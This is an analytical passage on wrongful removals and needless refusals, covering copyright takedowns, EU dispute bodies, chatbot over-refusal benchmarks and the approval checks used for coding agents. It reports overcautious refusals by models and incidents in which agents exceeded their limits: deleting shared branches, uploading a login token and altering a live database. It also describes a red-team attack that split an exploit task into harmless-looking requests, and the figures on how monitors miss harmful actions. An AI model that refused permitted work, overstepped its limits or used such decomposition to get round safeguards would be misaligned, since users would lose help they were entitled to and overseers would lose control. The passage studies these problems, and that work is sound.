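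The results were worse in a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, where 70% of requests were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the sample, but even without that person's requests, the figure was 37%.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that journalists applied the main figure from Urban and colleagues' study to all takedown requests, although nearly all the notices in the archive had gone to Google. This is a fair criticism of the news coverage, and the researchers also warn against generalising. The objection to Google's funding is weaker, because they disclosed it and say that no funder influenced or reviewed the work before publication.

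The study also leaves out permissive errors, in which platforms fail to remove unlawful material. In a review of research on excessive removal, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) hoped for more data from copyright owners and others harmed by such material, which could show how often these errors occur.

### False complaints against competitors and journalists

In November 2023 Google sued two people in Vietnam and their unnamed associates. The *Complaint* (2023) alleges that they used at least 65 accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, apparently to remove rival T-shirt sellers from Google's search results. Google suspected their notices against another half a million addresses were also false. Google says in *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* that the false claims removed the websites of over 100,000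 businesses and cost them millions of dollars. The number of businesses may be much lower, because one shop can have many web addresses.

In September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently banned the defendants in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) from sending false notices or creating Google accounts. The court ruled by default because the defendants never appeared, so nobody challenged Google's evidence. Google also had a financial reason to sue, because it lost revenue when its advertisers' pages disappeared from search results. It has less reason to go to court for a small news site that buys no advertising.

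News organisations have been frequent targets. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) describes a Press Gazette article that criticised a casino marketing company. Google removed the article from its results after a complaint falsely alleged that Press Gazette had copied it from a Reddit post, which was about a different subject. Harvard Law School's *Shine On* describes a 2020 Wall Street Journal investigation that found hundreds of fraudulent filings, including one against an investigative article about a businessman with alleged ties to organised crime.

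Some false complaints may be careless rather than malicious. The Berkman Klein Center's *More Local News Caught in Flood of Unrelated Copyright Takedown Requests* (2024) reports that many local news pages appeared in requests that had nothing to do with them. Lumen's researchers suspected that an automated system was responsible.

A false complaint costs almost nothing to send, whereas a patent applicant who files again after a refusal pays thousands of dollars for each attempt. Suppose removing a rival's page is worth $200 to the sender and one false notice in 1,000 leads to a judgment. Damages would have to exceed $200,000 to make the notice unprofitable, and the court would still have to collect the money from someone who may live abroad under another name.

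Stopping false notices before they succeed is therefore better, but checking every notice is impractical. Google says it receives requests against more than 600 million web addresses a year. Checking each address for one minute would take about 5,000 full-time staff. A search engine could instead have staff check requests that target established news sites or come from new senders. Several services told Urban and colleagues that first-time and occasional senders were the most likely to send poor notices. The search engine could also audit a random 5,000 removals to estimate how many false notices still get through, which would take about 830 hours at ten minutes each.

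### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has since taken a similar approach to more harmful material. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such images, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this requirement. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation.

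A valid request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is short. Playboy's instructions for its website, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, call for a signature, the location of the image, contact details and a brief good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent to its publication. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material was lawful. Unlike the DMCA, it has no counter-notice process or specific penalty for false requests.

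Platforms have strong reason to act quickly. Other people can copy an intimate image within hours, and removing the original later does not restore the victim's privacy. If a platform removes a lawful picture by mistake, it can put the picture back. This difference justifies a low threshold for removal and a short deadline, but it does not justify leaving removals unreviewed.

The DMCA's counter-notice would be a bad model, because a victim would have to sue within about two weeks to keep the image from returning. Even an ordinary review could do more harm than good. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests, 900 genuine and 100 false. Count removing a lawful picture as one unit of harm and leaving up a genuine intimate image as 50. If reviewers restore 80 of the lawful pictures but also 9 of the genuine intimate images, they prevent 80 units of harm and cause 450. If they still restore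 80 lawful pictures, the review is worthwhile only if they restore no more than one genuine intimate image.

Reviewers could restore only material that the law plainly doesn't cover, such as a photograph of a politician giving a speech. Reported material would stay down during the review. This would protect journalism from the most obviously false requests without asking reviewers to guess whether someone in a real intimate image had consented.

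The FTC's early enforcement has focused on images that platforms leave up. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited people to report platforms that had missed the deadline. FTC (2026) guidance also tells platforms to be ready to show that they comply and to let people track their requests. The National Law Review reports that the agency has urged platforms to accept requests from people without accounts. This helps victims but also makes false requests easier.

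These measures can show whether platforms respond in time, but not how much lawful material they remove. A random audit would be harder to justify here than in copyright, because it would require platforms to keep intimate images and show them to more people. A regulator could start with removals that uploaders dispute, and check a wider sample only if many of those removals were wrong.

### Complaints from both sides in the EU

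Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, platforms can also be liable if they knowingly leave illegal material up. But the DSA protects users much better against wrongful removal. A platform must explain its decision to the user and, unless it is a small company, offer a free complaints procedure. People who reported material can use the same procedure if the platform leaves it up.

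Either side can then go to an independent dispute body. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that these bodies can consider takedowns, account suspensions and decisions to leave reported content online. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) explains that they must be impartial and charge users at most a nominal fee. Their decisions do not bind the platform.

Hearing complaints from both the users who report posts and the users who wrote them can reduce both wrongful removals and failures to remove unlawful posts. Suppose users report 10,000 posts, of which 6,000 are unlawful and 4,000 are lawful. The platform wrongly leaves up 600 of the unlawful posts and wrongly removes 1,200 of the lawful ones. Those entitled to complain contest half of the wrong decisions against them and 5% of the correct ones, and reviewers decide 80% of complaints correctly.

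| Who can complain | Lawful posts removed | Unlawful posts left up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,200 | 600 |
| Only people whose posts the platform removed | 720 | 654 |
| Only people who reported posts | 1,228 | 360 |
| Both | 748 | 414 |

The result depends on somebody having a reason to complain about each kind of error. That is likely when a post defames a particular person, but less likely when it harms the public in general.

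The DSA also restricts abusive complainants without requiring a lawsuit. If someone frequently submits plainly unfounded notices, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It must likewise suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal content. Suspension is quicker than suing and does not require proof of what the sender knew, but it would have little effect on someone with 65 accounts unless the platform could link the accounts. The DSA's complaint rules cover online platforms but not search engines, so they would not have helped Press Gazette when its article disappeared from Google's results.

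### What the European reversal figures can show

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) summarises figures the European Commission published in February 2026. Users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures, and the platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. The contested decisions include removing content, suspending accounts and making posts less visible.

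This shows that an accessible complaints procedure can correct far more errors than the DMCA's counter-notice ever did. But the 30% reversal rate covers only the decisions people chose to contest, as with patients' appeals against insurers' denials, so it is not the error rate of all moderation decisions. The platforms also reviewed their own decisions, often against their own rules rather than the law. A falling reversal rate could therefore mean that they had become more accurate or that they had become less willing to admit mistakes.

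Independent bodies could check the platforms' judgment, but few disputes reach them. According to Pingen, they reviewed just over 1,800 cases in the same period, or roughly one for every 64,000 complaints that platforms had rejected. Even reviewing many more cases would reveal little if platforms withheld the evidence. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, identifies limited participation and information-sharing by platforms as obstacles. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, one of the dispute bodies, so they have an interest in stronger duties to cooperate.

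Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre accepts cases about material left up as well as material removed. It disagreed with about 65% of the removals it considered under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, which is a reason for platforms to check how they apply those rules.

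Appeals Centre Europe reports that in most disputes about suspended accounts, the platform was unable or unwilling to supply the disputed content. According to Black Belt News Network, YouTube, which the centre had earlier singled out as the least cooperative platform, strongly disputed the centre's findings, saying the centre had not reviewed all the material. If a dispute body rules for the user whenever the platform sends nothing, its reversal rate will partly measure how well platforms cooperate, rather than how accurate their decisions are. Dispute bodies should therefore report those cases separately, and give one reversal rate for removals and another for decisions to leave material up.

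## Chatbot refusals: harmful answers and needless refusals

People can complain to a website that removes their post, but when a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user usually has nowhere to appeal and either rewords the question or gives up. Developers can find needless refusals by testing for them, but until 2023 most safety tests covered only harmful answers.

### A perfect score for refusing everything

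A chatbot tested only for harmful answers can get a perfect score by refusing everything, as can any check judged only by what it wrongly allows. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest* that such a model would be harmless but useless.

The flaw does more damage when developers use the score in training to decide which responses to reward and which to penalise. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 requests with the word "kill", of which 900 are harmful and 100 are harmless, such as how to kill a frozen program. One model learns to refuse every request containing the word. Another learns to work out what the user means and gets 2% of each kind wrong. The first gives no harmful answers and the second gives 18, so training that penalises only harmful answers favours the first. Training that penalised needless refusals equally would favour the second, which makes 20 errors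 in total compared with the first model's 100.

Röttger and colleagues found signs that this had happened. When they asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, it replied that it could not help people obtain illegal drugs. They call the problem lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words instead of the whole sentence. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's safety training data, but they could not check because Meta had not published it.

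### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest contains 250 safe questions that sound unsafe. The researchers wrote them by hand in ten groups, including figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. They then changed a few words to make 200 unsafe questions for comparison. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. Members of the team read and classified every response.

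| Model | Safe questions refused, fully or partly | Unsafe questions answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 59.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 without it | 29.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.6% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 0.5% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. Judged only by harmful answers, both versions of Llama 2 would rank above GPT-4 and tie with each other, even though the original system prompt doubled the needless refusals. Meta dropped the prompt after criticism, including an early version of the study.

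XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. To generate harder ones automatically, they first had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories. Mixtral then rewrote each request into five that sounded harmful but were meant to be safe. After three other models voted on which of these were safe, 80,000 remained. Cui and colleagues also made a hard subset of about 1,000 requests that several leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful requests.

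Among 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard subset of harmless requests, and GPT-4o refused 7%. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of this subset and a later version refused 13%, but the later version refused only 62% of the harmful requests.

Despite the correlation, developers do not always have to trade one error for the other. Models that recognise harm equally well but differ in caution would produce the same pattern. A model that recognises harm better can reduce both errors. The GPT-4 models refused far more harmful requests than the later GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about as few harmless ones.

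The rates on the hard subset also exaggerate the problem, because Cui and colleagues chose requests that several models had refused. Some of those refusals may have been right. They estimate that up to 1.8% of the requests that passed the vote were harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. Models refuse harmful requests more often, so this selection would concentrate the mislabelled requests in the hard subset.

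### OpenAI's safe completions

Both tests mostly treat a response as either a refusal or an answer, but a chatbot can also answer part of a question. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began training its models to do this. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, using two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. It had learned to decide by the user's apparent intention, which a malicious user can disguise.

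The new training judges the response instead. For each response to a safety-related request, one score measures safety (s) and another measures helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The scores below are invented.

| Response to a risky request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
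| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General explanation without working details | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

A bare refusal therefore scores no higher than a dangerous answer, so a model can no longer do well by refusing everything. But a catastrophic answer scores no worse than any other clear violation, because the formula never gives a score below zero. Suppose a full answer would score 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while a cautious answer would reliably score 0.5. The full answer has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a violation is below 50%, however terrible the violation would be. The extra caution has to come from OpenAI's written policy, which rules out detailed answers on the most dangerous subjects, whoever asks. The policy's criteria include whether a response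 would materially lower the barrier to harm. If a user openly states a harmful intention, the model should refuse to give even general information.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe as the other model on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the models on 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the other's, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

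Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained on safe completions. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Its mistakes were also milder. On requests related to biological weapons, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the two models differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of the training method's effect.

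The gain in helpfulness depends partly on how the researchers define helpfulness. On their scale, a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and concrete alternatives can score 3. XSTest counts a response that offers only alternatives as a full refusal. When GPT-5 received the firework question, it withheld the numbers and suggested asking the manufacturer. For a professional who needed those numbers, this would still have been a restrictive error, though a less frustrating one than a flat refusal. Some later research openly keeps the refusal and tries to improve what comes with it. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers a model towards adding explanations and constructive suggestions when it refuses.

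### Error rates in 2026

AI companies now often report both errors in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out two months before Fable 5.2, reports tests of five models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table converts the results into miss rates and false-block rates, first for the model alone and then with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai.

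| Model | Miss rate, alone | Miss rate, claude.ai | False-block rate, alone | False-block rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | – | 0.03% | – |

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt prevents 486 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests and adds 34 refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. If one sensitive request in ten is harmful, the prompt adds less than one needless refusal for each harmful answer it prevents. If one in a thousand is harmful, it adds about 70, and is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 70 times as bad as a needless refusal.

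Some of the "harmful" grades are debatable. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but described how to inject more safely, and the grader counted this as harmful. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict, but a nurse at a drug clinic might have given the same advice.

OpenAI's figures are not comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of cyberattack jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's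 8.5% miss rate on these jailbreaks doesn't show that it is less safe than Fable 5.1, whose 5.33% miss rate comes mostly from plain requests.

Both companies ran their main tests without their production classifiers, which are separate systems that screen conversations and can block them. As a result, the reported false-block rates are much lower than what some users experience. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5's false-block rate was below 1%. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 on economically useful tasks, the safeguards passed about 8% of them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

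In August 2026, Anthropic loosened these safeguards. It cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). False alarms still occur, however. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, but it scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench because the cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity (paddo, 2026, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*). A system card should therefore give the false-block rate for the whole system as well as for the model alone.

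### Refusal in Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It relies mostly on Claude's judgment but includes a few absolute prohibitions called hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing, because they limit what it may do and never require it to prevent something. But the constitution also says that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

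These positions are consistent, because a refusal can satisfy every hard constraint and still be the wrong response. Similarly, a pharmacist who fills no prescriptions will never break the rule against selling poison, but will still be a bad pharmacist.

Deciding what Claude should do is harder when it is unsure whether a request falls under a hard constraint. If even the smallest chance of breaking one were unacceptable, Claude would have to refuse almost every question about viruses. The constitution avoids this by applying the constraints only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows that it would be doing the prohibited thing or thinks it quite likely. But for a catastrophic harm, the threshold rule can justify refusing at a probability far below "quite likely", so Claude has to use its judgment in cases the hard constraints don't cover. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might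 plausibly send the same message, and says that some requests are too dangerous to answer even if only one sender in a million would misuse the response.

Anthropic relies mostly on the model's judgment but also sets some absolute rules, which it argues make a model more predictable and easier to test. It admits that rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* adds that Anthropic gives priority to safety and the hard constraints because it worries that its attempt to teach Claude good values will fail. A model with poor judgment could still follow a simple prohibition, partly because refusing is always one way to comply.

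Anthropic's classifiers are harder to reconcile with the constitution, because they block many harmless requests regardless of how Claude would judge them. This is defensible if Anthropic counts those refusals against the classifiers and tries to reduce them. Anthropic partly does this in its system card, which compares how often different models' safeguards block defensive security work.

### When leaning towards refusal is worth the cost

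The case for leaning towards refusal is strongest for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Nobody can take back such an answer, whereas a researcher who gets a needless refusal can often find the information elsewhere. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A miss rate that looks low on a test of single requests may therefore be too high for the worst harms.

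Developers can reduce needless refusals for legitimate users by making safeguards stricter for some people than for others. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, with looser biology safeguards, to researchers it has vetted. OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This approach depends on accurate vetting and flagging, and someone flagged by mistake will get more needless refusals than before.

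The risk of catastrophe does not justify refusing ordinary medical and legal questions. In OR-Bench, leading models refused questions about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries and about legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered. A school nurse might ask the first, and someone leaving a violent partner might ask the second. People who can easily consult a doctor or lawyer lose little when a model refuses, but others may have nobody better to ask. The low false-block rates in 2026 suggest developers have largely fixed this for simple questions, though questions that touch on virology or toxicology can still trigger a classifier.

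In cybersecurity, a needless refusal can be dangerous, because a company that cannot get help fixing a security flaw stays open to attack. Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, write that excessive caution does not obviously cause harm. Attackers and defenders often ask the same questions, so Anthropic decides what to allow partly by considering which side benefits more. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but its safeguards restrict the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be working from. These safeguards still block more defensive coding than Opus 5's do, and Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin because the new model is more capable. People can also deliberately trigger false alarms to stop others from using a system.

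Stricter refusals would not necessarily stop a determined attacker. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to produce working attacks on known security flaws. It never got one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it succeeded by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests to Fable 5.1, such as fixes and explanations, and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic could not have blocked those requests without refusing the same help to defenders, and it expects weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own.

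## Coding agents: automatic checks that approve or block actions

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write code, run commands and change files. When a check wrongly blocks an action, the agent can often find another way to do the job, so needless refusals often matter less than they do with chatbots. A wrongful approval can do more damage than a bad chatbot answer, because the agent may delete a database before anyone reads what it did.

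Anthropic lists incidents in which agents used by its own staff tried to help but went beyond what the user had asked for. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database.

The usual safeguard is a permission prompt. In its manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks the user for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. People who answer dozens of prompts a day tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue, and some turn the prompts off. In March 2026 Anthropic described an alternative called auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August.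 According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode for all interactive terminal sessions.

### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the check. The agent can read files, search them and make plans without it, because these actions change nothing. It can also edit files in the user's project folder, where version control (a record of every change) lets the user undo a mistake. Users can add other actions that always run, although auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow almost any command. The check covers the rest, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

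The check has two stages, both run on the same model. The first quickly allows or blocks each action, with instructions to lean towards blocking. Allowed actions run at once, while blocked ones go to the second stage, which reasons step by step before deciding. This saves time and money because only a few actions need the slow reasoning, but it also means that only refusals are checked again. The second stage has the same information as the first, so it can correct a hasty misreading but can't fill in missing facts.

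Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision. It leaves out the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, the check may be unable to determine whose file or job an action affects. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the check is supposed to block the action, since the job might belong to a colleague.

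### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions and published the results in March 2026.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

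The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set is missing harmful actions that nobody noticed. If those are subtler, the true miss rate is probably higher.

The formula for a second look at refusals implies that the second stage reverses about 95% of the first stage's wrongful blocks, which lowers the share of acceptable actions that are blocked from 8.5% to about 0.4% (8.5% × (1 − 0.95)). It also reverses about 11% of the rightful blocks, which raises the share of actions that are wrongly approved, among those that should be blocked, from 6.6% to about 17% (6.6% + 93.4% × 0.11).

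Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are, which Anthropic doesn't report. If 50 of every 10,000 checked actions are harmful, the second stage prevents about 806 needless blocks per 10,000 actions but lets through about 5 more harmful ones. Ignoring running costs, it is worthwhile only if one missed harmful action does less damage than about 155 needless blocks.

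| Harmful actions per 10,000 | Needless blocks avoided | Extra harmful actions allowed | Second stage pays if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 810 | 0.5 | 1,557 blocks |
| 50 | 806 | 5 | 155 blocks |
| 200 | 794 | 21 | 38 blocks |
| 500 | 770 | 52 | 15 blocks |

The second stage is therefore easier to justify for a well-behaved agent than for a reckless one. It released about 5 of the roughly 49 harmful actions that the first stage had caught, but with so few test cases, the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 22%. With 50 harmful actions per 10,000, that range puts the break-even point between about 80 and 390 blocks.

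The type of harm also matters. The second stage released only about 4% of the data leaks that the first had caught, which would raise the break-even point to about 410 blocks. But nobody can take back a leaked password or customer list, so one leak could easily do more harm than 410 short delays. Anthropic has since put sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that the check should never approve. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

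### Why a wrongful block can be cheap

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to pursue the forbidden result by another route. Anthropic says a wrongful block usually results in a single retry. If every block ended the session, even a false-block rate of 0.4% would be a serious nuisance on long tasks.

A strict check is easier to justify when needless blocks do little harm. If a retry delays the agent by 30 seconds, 155 needless blocks add about 78 minutes of waiting. The second stage is worthwhile only if a miss does less damage than that delay, and losing a live database does far more damage. By this reasoning, Anthropic would do better to drop the second stage and accept the extra blocks.

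But a block does little harm only while blocks are rare. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user to step in. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. The second stage therefore spares the user interruptions as well as saving the agent time. If no user is available, as in an automated overnight run, Claude Code ends the process at the limit, so a needless block can lose a night's work.

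The limits exist because a run of blocks usually means something is wrong. Either the agent keeps trying to reach a result the user wouldn't want, or the check is wrongly blocking a legitimate task, and the user is well placed to tell which. A limit also prevents endless attempts, which are a risk because a bad action needs to pass only once, as with repeated patent applications.

Approvals never trigger a similar referral, however many there are. A hundred approvals in a row are normal when nearly every action is safe, and asking the user to confirm them would bring back the prompts that auto mode was meant to replace. This is a sensible use of the user's limited attention, but it means the user sees only what the check has blocked. A harmful action that the check approves on the first attempt doesn't count toward a referral.

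### How carefully people read permission prompts

Having a person review every action instead might give worse results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

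Adding such a reviewer to the check would achieve little, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

The study probably overstates how careless people are at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also designed the study, owns the product and wanted to make auto mode the default. Most importantly, the comparison counts only permissive errors, since Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode stopped safe commands in the study.

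Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. These figures are limited evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts if one in 200 concerned a harmful action. People may also reject a plan because they dislike its design rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the figures are consistent with people giving plans more thought than commands.

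Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves favorably in such surveys, so the real figures may be worse. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of working faster.

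Uninformative prompts are partly responsible for poor user review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most commercial products show the user a raw command on a single line, with little information about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. A user who approves a command they can't understand provides no more review than an insurer's doctor who signs a denial without opening the file.

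People did better, though still not well, in an experiment with milder actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

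People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. In a second group, a model approved eight of the actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. This group stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions and allowed 96.9% of the necessary ones. With so few participants, the differences could be due to chance.

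The model had therefore picked out every unrequested action, and the people then approved almost half of them. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since more than 80% of each group was happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. But the result shows that referring an action to a person doesn't make it safe.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. It stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Choosing "ask" left the decision to a later prompt, and participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw there. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group.

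### When asking more often makes things worse

A stricter check can lead to more harm if each referral uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action among the first 25 referrals. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further referral, until it reaches a minimum of 20% after 65 referrals.

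Turan applied this model to 125 deliberately difficult actions. When the check referred all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer soon tired. When it referred only the riskiest 64%, 42% did. With a reviewer who tires after 50 referrals instead of 25, the best share to refer was 72%.

The model assumes the fatigue that drives this result, so it doesn't prove that real reviewers behave this way. Anthropic's testers did get worse as prompts piled up, but they started at 17%, not 100%. A reviewer who starts that low has less attention to waste, so the best policy would depend much more on the check itself.

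Turan also shows that it can be unclear what counts as an error. Three language models simulating reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The cautious reviewer rated 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Turan counts allowing a catastrophic action as 50 times as bad as needlessly referring a safe one. If a miss were likewise 50 times as bad as a needless block, auto mode's second stage would be worthwhile if 50 in every 10,000 actions were harmful, but not if 200 were.

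Some of the damage may last beyond a single session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise agents for long periods lose the skills they need to do it. They recommend rotating reviewers and slowing them down at important moments.

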